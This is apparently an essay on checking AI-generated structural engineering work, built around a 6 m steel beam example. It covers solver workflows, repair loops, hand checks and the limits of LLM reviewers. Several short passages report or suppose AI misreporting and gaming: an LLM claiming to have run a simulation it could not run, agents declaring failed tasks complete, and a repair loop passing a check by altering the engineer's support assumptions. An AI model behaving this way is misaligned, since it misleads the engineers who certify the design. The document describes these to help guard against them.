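The opinion also goes further than the rules on tool qualification. NSPE requires the signing engineer to be in "responsible charge", which means active involvement from conception to completion. Reviewing documents after someone else has prepared them does not count. An engineer could therefore find every mistake in an AI-generated design and still not be entitled to seal it. To meet NSPE's definition, the engineer also has to set the constraints, make the design decisions and challenge the tool's suggestions along the way.

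The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors (2025) has since turned similar principles into instructions for licensees in *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services*. Licensees must oversee all data inputs and be able to reproduce the output without any AI program. The board also advises against using AI on projects where the licensee has no established competence.

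For the 6 m beam, an engineer who can work out 19.2 mm from the standard formula meets the requirement to reproduce the output. To reproduce a surrogate model's prediction, the engineer would probably need access to a solver and the skill to run it. The board also expects records of the data inputs, the processing methods, any assessment of the AI tool and the validation procedures, so that the engineer can later show who was in charge of the work.

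## Letting the AI prepare the model and a solver do the calculation

The North Carolina board expects engineers to be able to reproduce an AI tool's output without AI. This is much easier if the LLM only prepares an input file and a solver does the calculation. An engineer can read the file, correct it and run it again years later, even if the provider has withdrawn the LLM.

Once the engineer has approved and saved the file, the LLM's random choices no longer affect the result, which is as repeatable as any other solver result. The file may still describe the wrong structure, though, and many of the remaining errors in the experiments are of this kind.

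### From a request to a checked design

Several research groups have built parts of this workflow. For the 6 m beam, a complete version would work like this:

1. The engineer asks for a steel beam that spans 6 m and carries 20 kN per metre. The LLM turns the request into named parameters, such as span, load and material. It also asks whether the ends can rotate and how much deflection the client allows.
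2. The software draws the proposed beam, an IPE 300 with ends that rotate freely. The engineer confirms the geometry, supports and loads.
3. A solver calculates a stress of 162 MPa and a deflection of 19.2 mm.
4. A rule-based program compares these results with the design limits. The client allows 15 mm, so the deflection is 28% too large.
5. The program sends the violation back to the LLM, along with the limit and an instruction to use a stiffer section. The LLM tries the next size up, an IPE 330, and the solver returns 13.7 mm.
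6. If the design still fails after a set number of attempts, the software stops and gives the engineer the list of violations.

The questions in step 1 matter because an LLM can fill gaps in a request without saying so. *MarkovSim* (Lei, Chen and Zhang, 2026) describes a request to model a cube under compression, with no size, material or load specified. An LLM immediately wrote a 193-line script for a 10 mm steel cube compressed by 0.5 mm. When the researchers added a step for asking questions, the LLM asked about all three missing details, as well as the supports, units, gravity and the results the engineer needed.

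Passing the parameters between stages in a fixed format also helps. *Automating structural reliability analysis with a multi-agent large language model framework* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which each stage must fill in certain fields before the next one can start. The software therefore catches a missing variable or a badly formed equation straight away, though it cannot catch a plausible but wrong number in the right field.

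Step 2 is meant to catch that kind of error. *Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework* draws a preview of the structure type, dimensions, supports and loads, and starts the analysis only after the user confirms them. The user can then notice, for example, that the LLM has confused the length of one span with the total length. An engineer would also want the preview to show the material and the design limits.

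### What the solver adds

Liu and colleagues' beam tests show which errors a solver removes. Their eight problems used 10 m beams, four with a support at each end and four with the second support at mid-span, so that half the beam overhung. Llama 3.3 had to find the support reactions, which are the forces the supports exert on the beam. The researchers moved the load along the beam in 1 m steps.

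When Llama answered the simply supported beam problems directly, its average accuracy fell from 94% with a short distributed load to 73% with an added point load. On one overhanging beam, accuracy fell below 10% at some load positions. Some wrong answers began with the right equations but contained algebra errors, and others gave the right force in the wrong direction.

A solver does not make slips like these, which helps explain why accuracy rose above 99% when Llama wrote OpenSeesPy code. But the researchers had also given Llama a worked example and explanations of the commands it tended to misuse. On three further problems, accuracy fell from almost 100% to zero without the worked example, and to between 3% and 62% without the explanations. The 99% figure therefore applies to a system that people had carefully prepared for beams.

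Newer models do better, but the errors that remained when Llama wrote code show that a solver does not catch errors in its input. Llama sometimes added a third support at the free end of an overhanging beam, and sometimes applied a distributed load from 0 to 2 m instead of from 1 m to 2 m. If the distributed load is 10 kN per metre and the beam also carries a 10 kN point load, the second error raises the total load from 20 kN to 30 kN, and the solver calculates reactions that exactly balance the 30 kN.

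The same division of work helps with harder calculations. Jeon and colleagues' system estimates the probability that a structure will fail, given the uncertainty in its loads and strength. On 20 problems, the median error in that probability was 3.8% when LLMs set up the problem and a solver did the calculation, and 76.6% when the system's main LLM answered directly. In one direct answer, the LLM introduced its numbers with "Running this simulation yields", although it had no way to run anything.

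The system calculated a failure probability of 0.12% for a bridge girder, when the reference value was 2.3%. The direct answer happened to be closer. One of the system's LLMs had chosen a method that approximates the boundary between safe and failed states as flat, but in this problem the boundary was strongly curved. The solver ran without any error message. In a separate test, the LLM that chooses the method agreed with the reference category on only 13 of the 20 problems, so an engineer should confirm the method as well as the loads and supports.

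### Frames, commercial programs and longer tasks

Frames are harder to describe than beams because the LLM has to work out where many beams and columns meet. *A Lightweight Large Language Model-Based Multi-Agent System for 2D Frame Structural Analysis* (Geng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 frames, ten times each. Gemini 2.5 Pro's scripts ran without an error 88.5% of the time, but only 37% were correct. Some incorrect scripts left out a joint, and others connected parts of the frame that were not next to each other.

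The researchers' own system used one agent to work out the geometry from written rules and another to turn it into code. Rule-based tools then checked for duplicate joints and members. On three of the simpler frames, all 30 runs were correct. When a single agent did both jobs with the same rules, all 30 were wrong, even though the code ran. The two-agent system was less accurate on complicated frames, falling to 60% on the worst one.

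Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026) used newer models on the same frames in a follow-up paper, *Automating Structural Analysis Across Multiple Software Platforms Using Large Language Models*. Some agents first wrote a single software-independent description of each frame, and others translated it into input for OpenSees and two widely used commercial programs, SAP2000 and ETABS. Over ten runs per frame, 98% of the OpenSees files, 100% of the SAP2000 files and 99% of the ETABS files were correct.

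General-purpose models working alone did much worse. GPT-5.2's OpenSees scripts ran 51% of the time and were correct 18% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro's scripts were correct 79% of the time, and every one that ran was correct, so as models improve, they can stop producing scripts that run but are wrong. Neither model produced a usable file for SAP2000 or ETABS. For example, GPT-5.2 often gave a table in the SAP2000 file slightly the wrong name, and the program could not import it. A failed import wastes time, but it shows the engineer that something is wrong.

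The high scores apply to rectangular frames and to requests that followed a fixed template with all the data filled in. Geng and colleagues suggest comparing the results from the three programs to increase confidence in the results. This would reveal a translation error in one file. But all three files come from the same description, so a wrong load there would produce the same wrong answer in all three programs.

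Lei and colleagues tried longer tasks in Abaqus. Their system, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote a plan, built the model one step at a time and checked each step before moving on. Some of the checks read numbers back from the model, and for others the LLM looked at a picture of it. The researchers ran six problems with published answers three times each, and 16 of the 18 runs came within 10% of the reference. (The true success rate could be noticeably higher or lower, with so few runs.)

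In one failed run, the units did not match between two steps. The system detected the mismatch only when it extracted the results, and its attempted repair damaged the model so badly that the run ended without an answer. In the other failed run, the system reported a stress of the right size but the wrong sign, which confuses tension with compression. Neither the system's checks nor the reviewer caught the error.

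The reviewer, a stronger LLM (Claude Opus 4.8) standing in for an engineer, checked the work 134 times and made 27 corrections. All of them concerned what the model was supposed to represent, such as the direction of a load or a shape shown in the problem's drawing, and none concerned how to operate Abaqus. This looks like a sensible division of labour, although the reviewer was not a human engineer. The reviewer's help also makes the pass rate harder to interpret, since one buckling problem passed all three times but needed three or four corrections in each run.

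### Sending violations back for repair

Most of these experiments ended when the solver returned an answer. A design also has to meet limits, and *Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework* tested an LLM that was told which limits its design violated and could try again. It gave 44 design tasks to DeepSeek V4. A rule-based program checked deflections against limits such as the span divided by 250, stresses against the strength of the material, and the slenderness of truss members in compression.

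The researchers first tested a single prompt, one agent with tools, and a team of five agents, all without feedback. Each met the design limits 56.8% of the time (25 of the 44 tasks), so the extra tools and agents made no difference. When the five-agent version was told which limits its design violated and could repair it, compliance rose to 98.6%.

| Structure | Tasks | Compliant without feedback | Compliant with feedback |
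|---|---|---|---|
| Simply supported beam | 12 | 100% | 100% |
| Cantilever beam | 8 | 100% | 100% |
| Continuous beam | 9 | 55.6% | 100% |
| Truss | 6 | 0% | 100% |
| Frame | 9 | 0% | 93.3% |

The temperature was 0 throughout, and the quality scores did not vary at all when the researchers repeated the one-shot designs. Yet the designs broke at least one limit in all 19 truss and frame tasks, so an engineer would have been wrong to take the identical scores as a good sign.

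Feedback also reduced the amount of material by about 5.8%. The one-shot designs had an average minimum safety factor of 10.4, which suggests that the LLM had made some members much bigger than necessary. With feedback, the average was 6.7.

The researchers tested which parts of the system mattered by removing them one at a time on nine of the tasks. Without the repair step, compliance fell from 100% to 71.1%. Removing a later step, which asks the LLM for three alternative designs and keeps the best, left compliance at 100% but lowered the average quality score from 72.4 to 67.5 out of 100. Removing the clauses quoted from the design codes, or the rules that stop the LLM from trading safety for economy, hardly changed the score.

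Six of the 440 runs with feedback ended in failure, all on frames. The LLM could resize the members but not change the layout, and some layouts were too poor to fix by resizing alone. After ten rounds the software stopped, marked the design as failed and listed the remaining violations for the engineer. This is much safer than what Gao and colleagues observed in *EngiWorld*, where agents usually declared the task complete at the end of a failed run.

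### How much the 98.6% proves

The same program guided the repairs and scored the finished designs. Repair ends when the program finds no more violations, so the 98.6% mainly shows how often the LLM could satisfy the program's checks within ten rounds. The result is only partly circular, because the program relies on a solver that the researchers had tested separately, and the LLM cannot override the program's results. If the inputs are right, a beam that passes the deflection check does meet that limit. But the score is not evidence that a design meets any requirement the program does not check.

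The checks the paper describes are also simple. The designer of a real steel beam has to check its connections, its resistance to sideways buckling and several combinations of loads. All 44 structures were two-dimensional, with deflection proportional to load.

The paper credits the improvement to the external checks and not to the LLM. The fall to 71.1% without the repair step supports crediting the checks. The evidence against crediting the LLM is a small comparison on the same five tasks, in which DeepSeek V4 complied in all 50 runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in all 15. Because neither model ever failed, the tasks were too easy to show whether one was better at complying than the other. The researchers left out a third model, Qwen-Max, because their software could not read its output.

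A comparison of the LLM with a conventional program would also have been useful. For the 6 m beam, a short script could try the IPE sections in order of size and stop at the first one that meets every limit. In a case this simple, the LLM probably contributes more by turning the request into parameters than by choosing the next section.

The paper's figures on where the improvement came from are also hard to reconcile. It classes eight of the 12 simply supported beams as undersized at the start, but reports that all 12 complied without repair. It classes all nine continuous beams as compliant at the start, but reports that only 55.6% complied without repair. The overall compliance rates may well be right, but it is hard to rely on the paper's estimate that repairing violations produced about 70% of the gain in quality on the undersized designs.

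In the repeated runs, a script answered the software's questions with default choices, and in Lei and colleagues' study an LLM stood in for the engineer. Neither experiment therefore shows how many wrong loads or supports an engineer would notice in a preview, particularly after approving fifty correct ones.

A repair loop also needs to stop the LLM from passing a check by changing the engineer's assumptions. Suppose the program reports a beam deflection of 19.2 mm against a limit of 15 mm. The LLM could change the ends from free to clamped in the model, which would reduce the calculated deflection to 3.8 mm without changing the actual building. The framework keeps the span and load fixed while it looks for better alternatives. A firm that builds its own loop should lock everything the engineer has confirmed, including the supports and the limits, and let the LLM change only the sections.

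The problem of a shared checker gets worse when the AI that does the work also writes the checks. Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, asked agents to write finite-element code, test it and correct it before submitting it. They studied 249 submissions that were still wrong. In 73%, the agent's tests did not cover enough of the task, and in 70%, the agent had relied on generic consistency checks. In 28.5%, the tests contained the same error as the code, so they did not catch it.

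A generic check can pass even when the model is wrong, as the 6 m beam shows. An agent that wrongly clamps both ends might check that the support forces add up to the total load. They do, at 60 kN each, but they would also add up with the correct supports, so this check can't reveal the error.

Using separate agents to write and test the code seems to help. When one agent did both, the best combination of model and software had a 78.8% chance of getting three attempts in a row right. With separate agents, this rose to 88.8%. Hamdi and colleagues call this arrangement exploratory, and two LLMs can still misread a specification in the same way. A testing agent that starts from the drawings or a published solution would be more independent than one that has only the same written request as the coding agent.

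### Errors that a solver cannot catch

A solver can reject a model that has no supports or contains an impossible command, but it cannot check whether the model matches the building the engineer intended. Each row of this table contains one wrong input for the 6 m beam that the solver would process without reporting an error.

| Wrong input | Correct input | Result with the wrong input | Correct result | Where to check the input |
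|---|---|---|---|---|
| Load of 20 kN in total | 20 kN per metre | 3.2 mm | 19.2 mm | Load schedule |
| Both ends clamped | Both ends free to rotate | 3.8 mm | 19.2 mm | Connection drawings |
| Steel, E = 210 GPa | Aluminium, E = 70 GPa | 19.2 mm | 57.7 mm | Material specification |
| Limit of 24 mm | Limit of 15 mm | 19.2 mm, which passes | 19.2 mm, which fails | Client's brief |

The first two errors make a beam that is too flexible look very stiff, so the repair loop would never start. With the wrong material, the loop would start but finish too early, rejecting the IPE 300 and accepting the IPE 330 with a calculated deflection of 13.7 mm. An aluminium beam of that shape would actually deflect about 41 mm.

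The calculation in the last row is correct. The framework's rule for a simply supported beam sets the limit at the span divided by 250, which is 24 mm here. If nobody enters the client's stricter limit, the software will approve the IPE 300.

Simple automatic checks on the model would miss all four errors. The framework checks that a model has joints, at least one restraint and applied loads. The third support that Llama wrongly added would pass the restraint check, which only requires a minimum number. To find an extra support, someone has to compare the model with the drawing.

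Another way to find such errors is to compare the model with one that somebody else has built. Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira (2026), in *Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design*, had an agent build factory models that predict how work will flow through machines and queues. It built a valid model in 93 of 108 attempts. In the other 15, the model ran normally but gave wrong answers, and only comparison with independent reference models revealed all 15.

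The comparison can also reveal mistakes made by people. In an industrial case, an agent rebuilt a published model of a welding workshop, once in the researchers' own simulator and once in ordinary code. Its results disagreed with those of the published model, which an expert had built and which contained an error. After the researchers corrected the error, the agent's models agreed with the corrected model to within 1%. On most projects, however, nobody has a second model of the same structure, so the engineer has to test the result another way.

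## Checking one result when the right answer is unknown

An engineer with only one result, and no second model to compare it with, can still find many of the errors in it. The Open University passes on some advice from NAFEMS, an international association for engineering simulation: assume computer results are wrong until they are at least the expected size and the support forces agree closely with a hand calculation. A fuller set of checks, roughly in order of effort, is:

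1. Restate the inputs and the requirement from the original documents.
2. Check the units and the rough size of the result.
3. Check equilibrium, or whatever else the physics conserves.
4. Compare the result with a simplified hand calculation.
5. Refine the mesh, if the result came from a solver.
6. Change an input and see whether the output changes as physics requires.
7. Recalculate independently, if an error would do enough harm to justify the work.

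Each check misses some errors, as three faults in the 6 m beam show. Suppose the specification limits the deflection to the span divided by 360, or 16.7 mm. The correct deflection is 19.2 mm, so the beam fails, but each of these faults leads an AI tool to approve it:

- **Misread load:** an agent takes 20 kN per metre as 20 kN in total, and its solver returns 3.2 mm.
- **Arithmetic slip:** an LLM assistant writes the right formula with the right numbers but works it out as 12.9 mm.
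- **Wrong limit:** a tool calculates 19.2 mm correctly but compares it with the span divided by 250, which is 24 mm.

### Inputs, units and size

The engineer should write down the inputs and the requirement from the drawings and specification before looking at the tool's version. Comparing the two lists will reveal a wrong limit and, if the tool lists its inputs with their units, a misread load. It will not reveal an arithmetic error made with correct inputs.

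The list should include the assumptions behind the model. In *Modelling process*, MacLeod and Weir (2021) review a computer model of a 10.5 m timber roof truss with crossed diagonals of thin steel wire. The support forces matched the load, and the force in the main timbers at mid-span was within 3% of a hand estimate. But a thin wire goes slack under compression, and the model let half the wires carry it. They found this error by going through the assumptions one at a time. The hand calculation for the wires could not have revealed the error, because it also split the force equally between the two wires in each panel.

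Checking the size of the result may make an engineer suspect the misread load. The deflection of 3.2 mm is less than a thousandth of the span, and the stress of 27 MPa is about a tenth of what ordinary structural steel can take. Both values are possible, but the engineer might wonder why anyone chose such a heavy beam. The slip's deflection of 12.9 mm looks normal. This check works best on errors of a factor of a thousand, such as newtons entered as kilonewtons.

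### Equilibrium and the hand calculation

The supports of a structure at rest must carry exactly the load on it, which here is 120 kN. With the misread load, the support forces add up to only 20 kN. The engineer has to work out the 120 kN from the drawings, because the load in the tool's model is also 20 kN and comparing the support forces with it would not reveal the error. MacLeod and Weir therefore compare the support forces with the load the engineer expected to apply. The equivalent check in a flow simulation is that as much fluid leaves as enters, and in a steady thermal simulation it is that as much heat leaves as enters.

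The other two faults pass this check, since both tools correctly give 60 kN at each support.

For a beam this simple, the hand formula gives the full answer, so it exposes both the misread load and the slip. For a more complicated structure, the hand calculation has to leave things out, so the engineer must decide how much disagreement to accept. MacLeod and Weir estimated a truss's deflection by hand as 95 mm, while the computer gave 78 mm. They accepted the 22% difference because the hand method ignored the bending stiffness of the timbers, which reduces the deflection. It is best to write down which way the two results should differ, and roughly by how much, before comparing them, because it is easy to find a reason for any gap afterwards.

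Skipping this check can be very expensive. In August 1991, the concrete base of the Sleipner A gas platform sank in a Norwegian fjord during construction. The total loss was about $700 million. According to NAFEMS's *The Sleipner Incident* (2016), the finite-element model had underestimated the shear forces near the failure by about 45%, although an engineer can use symmetry and equilibrium to calculate the shear force in that wall exactly by hand. The designers had also overestimated the wall's strength.

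The engineers did check some results by hand. Collins, Vecchio and colleagues explain in *Failure of an Offshore Platform* (2000) that the design software examined several thousand locations under several hundred loadings and selected the critical locations for manual checking. The shear forces it used were too low, so it did not select the ends of the walls that failed. An AI tool that suggests which of its own results need checking could mislead an engineer in the same way, so the engineer should independently choose at least some of the results to check.

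### Refining the mesh

A finite-element solver gets closer to the exact solution of its equations as the elements in its mesh get smaller, so engineers estimate the error by repeating the calculation with finer meshes. NAFEMS's *The Importance of Mesh Convergence Part 1* recommends at least three runs to plot how the result converges, and says that refining the mesh around the regions of interest is enough.

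Autodesk's *Mesh convergence* suggests stopping when the stress changes by less than 1% or 2% between successive meshes. Deflections usually settle sooner than stresses. This stopping rule only works if each mesh is much finer than the last. The NPARC Alliance's *Examining Spatial (Grid) Convergence*, a tutorial from a US government partnership that develops flow-simulation software, warns that barely refining the mesh can make the change look small.

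The tutorial includes an example with three grids for the air intake of a supersonic aircraft, each with half the spacing of the one before. The result, a measure of how much pressure the intake preserves, was 0.96178, then 0.96854, then 0.97050. The two changes are 0.00676 and 0.00196, so halving the spacing made the change about 3.45 times smaller. If that continues, all the later changes together add up to:

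0.00196 / (3.45 − 1) ≈ 0.0008

The result is therefore converging to about 0.9713. Multiplying the remaining difference of 0.0008 by a safety factor of 1.25 gives an error band of about 0.1% of the result.

Some results never settle on a value as the mesh gets finer. At a perfectly sharp internal corner, the calculated stress rises without limit, so it depends only on the size of the mesh elements. The engineer has to model the corner's real radius instead.

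Mesh refinement does not test the inputs. With the misread load, the results would settle neatly on 3.2 mm.

### Metamorphic testing

Even if nobody knows the right answer to a problem, an engineer may know how the answer should change when the problem changes. Metamorphic testing uses this knowledge to look for errors. Chen, Cheung and Yiu proposed it in *Metamorphic Testing* (1998) for programs whose output is hard to check, such as one that finds the shortest route through a large network. The shortest distance from A to B may be unknown, but if every road is two-way, it must equal the shortest distance from B to A.

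*Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) divides metamorphic testing into four steps. The tester chooses an input, changes it in a way that has a known consequence, runs the program on both versions, and checks whether the outputs have the expected relation. If they do not, the program has a fault, but a program that passes the check may still have one.

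For the 6 m beam, the relations come from the deflection formula, in which δ is proportional to wL⁴. Doubling the load doubles the deflection. Making the span 10% longer, with the same load per metre, multiplies it by 1.1⁴, or 1.464. Here are the results for a correct tool, the misread load and a slip that happens only in the original calculation:

| Test | Correct tool | Misread load | Arithmetic slip |
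|---|---|---|---|
| Original result | 19.2 mm | 3.2 mm | 12.9 mm |
| Load doubled | 38.5 mm (× 2) | 6.4 mm (× 2) | 38.5 mm (× 2.98) |
| Span of 6.6 m, in a new request | 28.2 mm (× 1.464) | 4.3 mm (× 1.331) | 28.2 mm (× 2.18) |
| Span of 6.6 m, edited in the tool's model | 28.2 mm (× 1.464) | 4.7 mm (× 1.464) | No model to edit |

The misread load passes the load test, but the result of the span test depends on where the engineer changes the span. The agent's model stores the load as 3.33 kN per metre, which is 20 kN divided by 6 m. If the engineer only edits the span in the model, the deflection grows by the correct factor of 1.464. If the engineer sends a new request for a 6.6 m beam, the agent spreads the same 20 kN over the longer span, and the deflection grows by a factor of only 1.1³, or 1.331. It is therefore better to repeat the whole process, starting with the request to the AI.

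A more direct test is to describe the same load in two ways. An agent that interprets both descriptions correctly will give the same deflection for "20 kN per metre" and for "120 kN in total, spread evenly". The agent that misread the load would give 3.2 mm for one and 19.2 mm for the other.

The tests reveal the slip only because the assistant does not repeat it. A tool that always makes the beam ten times too stiff, because of a wrong unit conversion, returns 1.92 mm and passes every test in the table. Li and Hai (2026), in *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*, prove a similar result for LLM-written models that find the cheapest or most profitable plan. If one number is wrong by a constant factor, no test that changes a single number at a time can reveal the error, though swapping all the data of two interchangeable items sometimes can.

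Li and Hai derived their tests from mathematical theory so that a correct model could never fail one. The tests flagged 0.0% of the correct models and caught 56.1% of the core errors the researchers had planted. An earlier method, which flags a model if its result barely moves when an input changes drastically, wrongly flagged 54.9% of the same correct models.

Engineers can also cause false alarms by using a relation that does not quite hold. If a correct tool includes the beam's own weight, about 0.4 kN per metre, doubling the other load multiplies the deflection by 1.98 instead of 2. The factor of 2 would be badly wrong for a beam that starts to yield. An engineer who is unsure of the exact factor can check just the direction of the change, for example that a longer beam deflects more, but this will catch fewer errors.

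LLMs can suggest relations, but an expert needs to review the suggestions. Zheng and colleagues describe an experiment on a program for thermal-hydraulic safety design in which an LLM-based method found all 44 relations that experts had identified and 24 more. In other experiments, LLMs made many suggestions that were either vague or plausible but wrong.

If the tool's answers vary between runs, a broken relation may mean only that the tool assumed different supports the second time. That is still worth knowing, but the engineer should repeat both requests before deciding what went wrong. Zheng and colleagues describe a testing system that allows for this variation by adding "inconclusive" to the usual verdicts of pass and fail.

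None of these tests reveals the wrong limit, because the deflections are right. To find it with this kind of test, the engineer has to change the requirement instead of the beam. If the engineer asks again with a limit of span/500, or 12 mm, and the tool still compares the deflection with 24 mm, it is not using the limit in the request.

### Recalculating independently

For the most important results, MacLeod and Weir suggest repeating the model with different software, different people or both. The *Calculation model design and check certificate*, a form from the UK-based Institution of Structural Engineers (IStructE), lists several levels of checking, from reviewing the design process, through spot checks on critical areas, to checking every element in detail.

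The second engineer should start from the drawings and specification, without seeing the tool's input file. An engineer who is given the file's 24 mm deflection limit may calculate the deflection correctly and approve the beam again, even if the limit is wrong.

| Check | Misread load | Arithmetic slip | Wrong limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restate inputs and requirement | Caught, if the tool lists its units | Missed | Caught |
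| Units and size | Possibly caught | Missed | Missed |
| Equilibrium | Caught: 20 kN, not 120 kN | Missed | Missed |
| Hand calculation | Caught | Caught | Missed |
| Mesh refinement | Missed | No mesh to refine | Missed |
| Load doubled | Missed | Caught, unless the slip repeats | Missed |
| Span 10% longer | Caught only with a new request | Caught, unless the slip repeats | Missed |
| Independent recalculation | Caught | Caught | Caught only from the specification |

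For a routine beam, restating the inputs and requirement and doing the hand calculation would catch all three faults in a few minutes. The other checks are more useful when the structure is too complicated to estimate closely by hand.

### Code, drawings and written requirements

An engineer can check generated code in much the same order, first writing down what it should return for a few known inputs. IStructE's *Calculation models* advises people checking engineering scripts to try zeros, negative numbers, unrealistic extremes and uncommon units, and to confirm that the script rejects invalid inputs with a clear message.

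The tests may be poor, particularly if an LLM wrote them. Hamdi and colleagues counted a test as successful only if it accepted a correct program and rejected deliberately faulty ones. Claude Fable 5.1 was the best of 15 models at writing finite-element code in a single attempt, with 87.1% of its programs correct, but only 49.9% of its tests succeeded. GPT-6 Astra had the highest test success rate, at 82.6%. A firm should therefore plant a few errors in the code to see whether its tests find them, whichever model wrote the code.

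For some simulation software, a program can compare the equations in an input file with the intended ones. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics* for MOOSE, an open-source finite-element platform whose input files name each term of the equations. They tested three LLMs on 220 simulation tasks. When the LLMs could use only error messages to repair their files, 39–40% of tasks ended with a file that ran but did not match the intended physics closely enough. Feedback from the comparison reduced this to 28–31%.

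Many simulations were still wrong, probably in part because an LLM inferred the "intended" equations from the request during repair, so a misreading could affect both sides of the comparison. The comparison also does not check the mesh or every material value.

If the specification is precise and the number of cases is limited, a computer can check all of them. Suppose an LLM writes a script that picks the smallest steel section for a simply supported beam. Spans from 3 m to 12 m in steps of 0.1 m, and loads from 1 to 40 kN per metre in whole numbers, give 91 × 40 = 3,640 cases. For each, a checking program can confirm that the chosen section meets the limit and that the next size down does not, or that no available section is large enough. A formal proof can cover every value in the range, including those between the steps. Both methods depend on the specification. Even with a flawless proof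 that every chosen beam meets span/250, the 6 m beam would still break the client's limit.

A program can check a drawing by reopening the file, counting and measuring the holes, and comparing them with the list in the brief, which also reveals any missing holes. If the engineer then makes a plate 20 mm wider, any edge distance that the brief fixes should stay the same. Nobody can prove that a bracket is easy to assemble, so someone who knows the assembly work still has to look at the drawing.

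Written requirements can also supply relations to test. *Multi-Agent Specification-based Metamorphic Testing of FMU-Based Simulations* (2026) describes LLM agents that extract requirements, turn them into relations and test whether simulation models satisfy them. For the car motor with the temperature cut-off, one relation could be that extra heat must never delay the cut-off. If the required response depends on ten yes-or-no conditions, a program can check all 1,024 combinations for any with no response or two conflicting responses.

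### A second AI as reviewer

A second LLM can review the result in seconds and comment on anything from the units to the limit, but it may make the same mistake as the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often agree when both are wrong, especially if they come from the same developer or share a base architecture. More accurate models also shared more errors, so choosing the two best models doesn't solve the problem.

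More reviewers help less than one might expect. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied ten LLMs acting as judges and found an average correlation of 0.21 between their errors. The ten provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. A standard formula for correlated measurements gives the same figure:

10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth fewer than five independent ones. If two judges are each wrong on about 10% of calculations and their errors are independent, both are wrong on about 1%. With a correlation of 0.21, this rises to 0.1² + 0.21 × 0.1 × 0.9, or about 2.9%.

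A different kind of AI may not be independent either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared LLMs with AI models built specifically to make judgements, and found that the two kinds made many of the same errors, even when the researchers used higher-tier models. The paper suggests several possible causes, including conventions not stated in the instructions and disagreement among the human raters. None of these three studies measured reviews of structural calculations, so their figures may not apply directly. But an unstated convention could easily mislead two LLMs about a beam, for instance if the request leaves out the supports and both assume clamped ends.

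A reviewer is more independent if it has different information from the tool or uses a different method. An LLM that sees only a finished beam calculation can redo the arithmetic and find a slip. It needs the original request to find a misread load, and the specification to find a wrong limit. It should also work out its own answer before seeing the tool's, preferably by running a solver.

In Hamdi and colleagues' trials with separate coding and testing agents, the testing agent received the task description and a compiled program it could run, but not the source code, so it couldn't simply follow the coding agent's reasoning. Some of the improvement may have come from better models, though, because these trials paired Claude Fable 5.1 with GPT-6 Astra, and the trials where one agent did both jobs used neither model.

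An engineer can test a reviewer's consistency by asking a question and its opposite, such as whether the load is right and whether it is wrong. A reviewer that answers yes to both is unreliable on that point. *METAMON* (2025) used this method to look for mismatches between software and its documentation. Zheng and colleagues report that 72% of its warnings were correct but that it found only 48% of the mismatches. Newer models may do better, but a reviewer that gives consistent answers can still be wrong.

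An AI reviewer's objections are therefore more useful than its approval. If it objects that the specification sets a limit of span/360, the engineer can look up the clause in a minute. Its approval is only as reliable as its record on similar work. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure how accurate the judges are and which mistakes they share. An engineering firm could build such a set from its own past errors and include correct calculations to measure how often the reviewer raises false alarms.

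## Measuring reliability over repeated runs

A firm that wants to use an AI tool on hundreds of jobs has to know how often the tool is wrong, which checking a single result can't show. To find out, it has to run the tool many times on problems with known answers. It needs an acceptance test, which is a set of cases with a rule, fixed in advance, for deciding whether the tool passes.

### Writing the test before running it

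Suppose a firm wants an agent to turn written requests for floor beams into solver files and report whether each beam meets its deflection limit. The firm can collect test cases if it defines the use as "single-span steel floor beams from 3 m to 12 m, with the supports, loads and limit stated in the request", whereas "helps with structural calculations" is too vague to test. The narrower definition also makes clear that a pass will not cover continuous beams.

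Most of the cases should be typical work, such as 100 requests picked at random from last year's jobs. The firm should also add difficult ones, such as requests with a load given as a total, mixed units or a beam that cannot carry its load. It should report the difficult cases separately, because they would otherwise lower the average below what the tool achieves in ordinary use. *Estimating Instrument Performance* (Lu, 2020), a guide to testing instruments such as radiation detectors, advises spreading a limited number of tests over many scenarios.

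An engineer then works out the correct answer to each case without the tool and sets the pass criterion before seeing the results, because it is usually possible to find a tolerance afterwards that the tool meets. For the agent, the criterion might require a deflection within 1% of the reference, the right load and supports in the model, and the right verdict against the limit. Recording the actual deflections is also useful, since a tool that is always within 0.1% and one that is often 0.9% out would get the same score.

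The rule has to cover runs that produce no answer. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a test of AI reasoning about health records, calculates its repeated-run figures only from cases that had a gradeable verdict on every attempt. That makes sense for comparing verdicts, but an engineer would count a run that never produces a solver file as a failure.

The firm should count serious errors separately. A crash wastes an hour, while approving a beam that is too weak could hurt someone, yet each adds one failure to the total. The firm might tolerate a few crashes but no unsafe approvals. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) includes useful instructions for such a log: entries should describe what the agent did, not what it supposedly failed to understand, and reviewers should not invent failures in sessions that had none. "Entered 20 kN as the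 total load" is a good entry because someone else can confirm it.

If an LLM grades the runs, its mistakes become part of the result. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, found that an LLM judge can produce false findings even when it agrees closely with human graders. Arawjo proposes having people grade a random sample of at least 15 cases and using their grades to correct the judge's scores. For beams, a script that compares numbers avoids the problem.

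### How much a row of passes proves

If every run independently has a probability p of being correct, the probability of n correct runs in a row is pⁿ. A tool that is right only 74% of the time will still pass ten runs out of ten about once in twenty attempts. Ten passes therefore cannot rule out a reliability of 74% at the usual 95% confidence. Setting pⁿ equal to 0.05 gives the lowest reliability that n passes leave plausible:

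lower limit = 0.05^(1/n)

| Passes without a failure | Lower limit at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 37% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |
| 2,995 | 99.9% |

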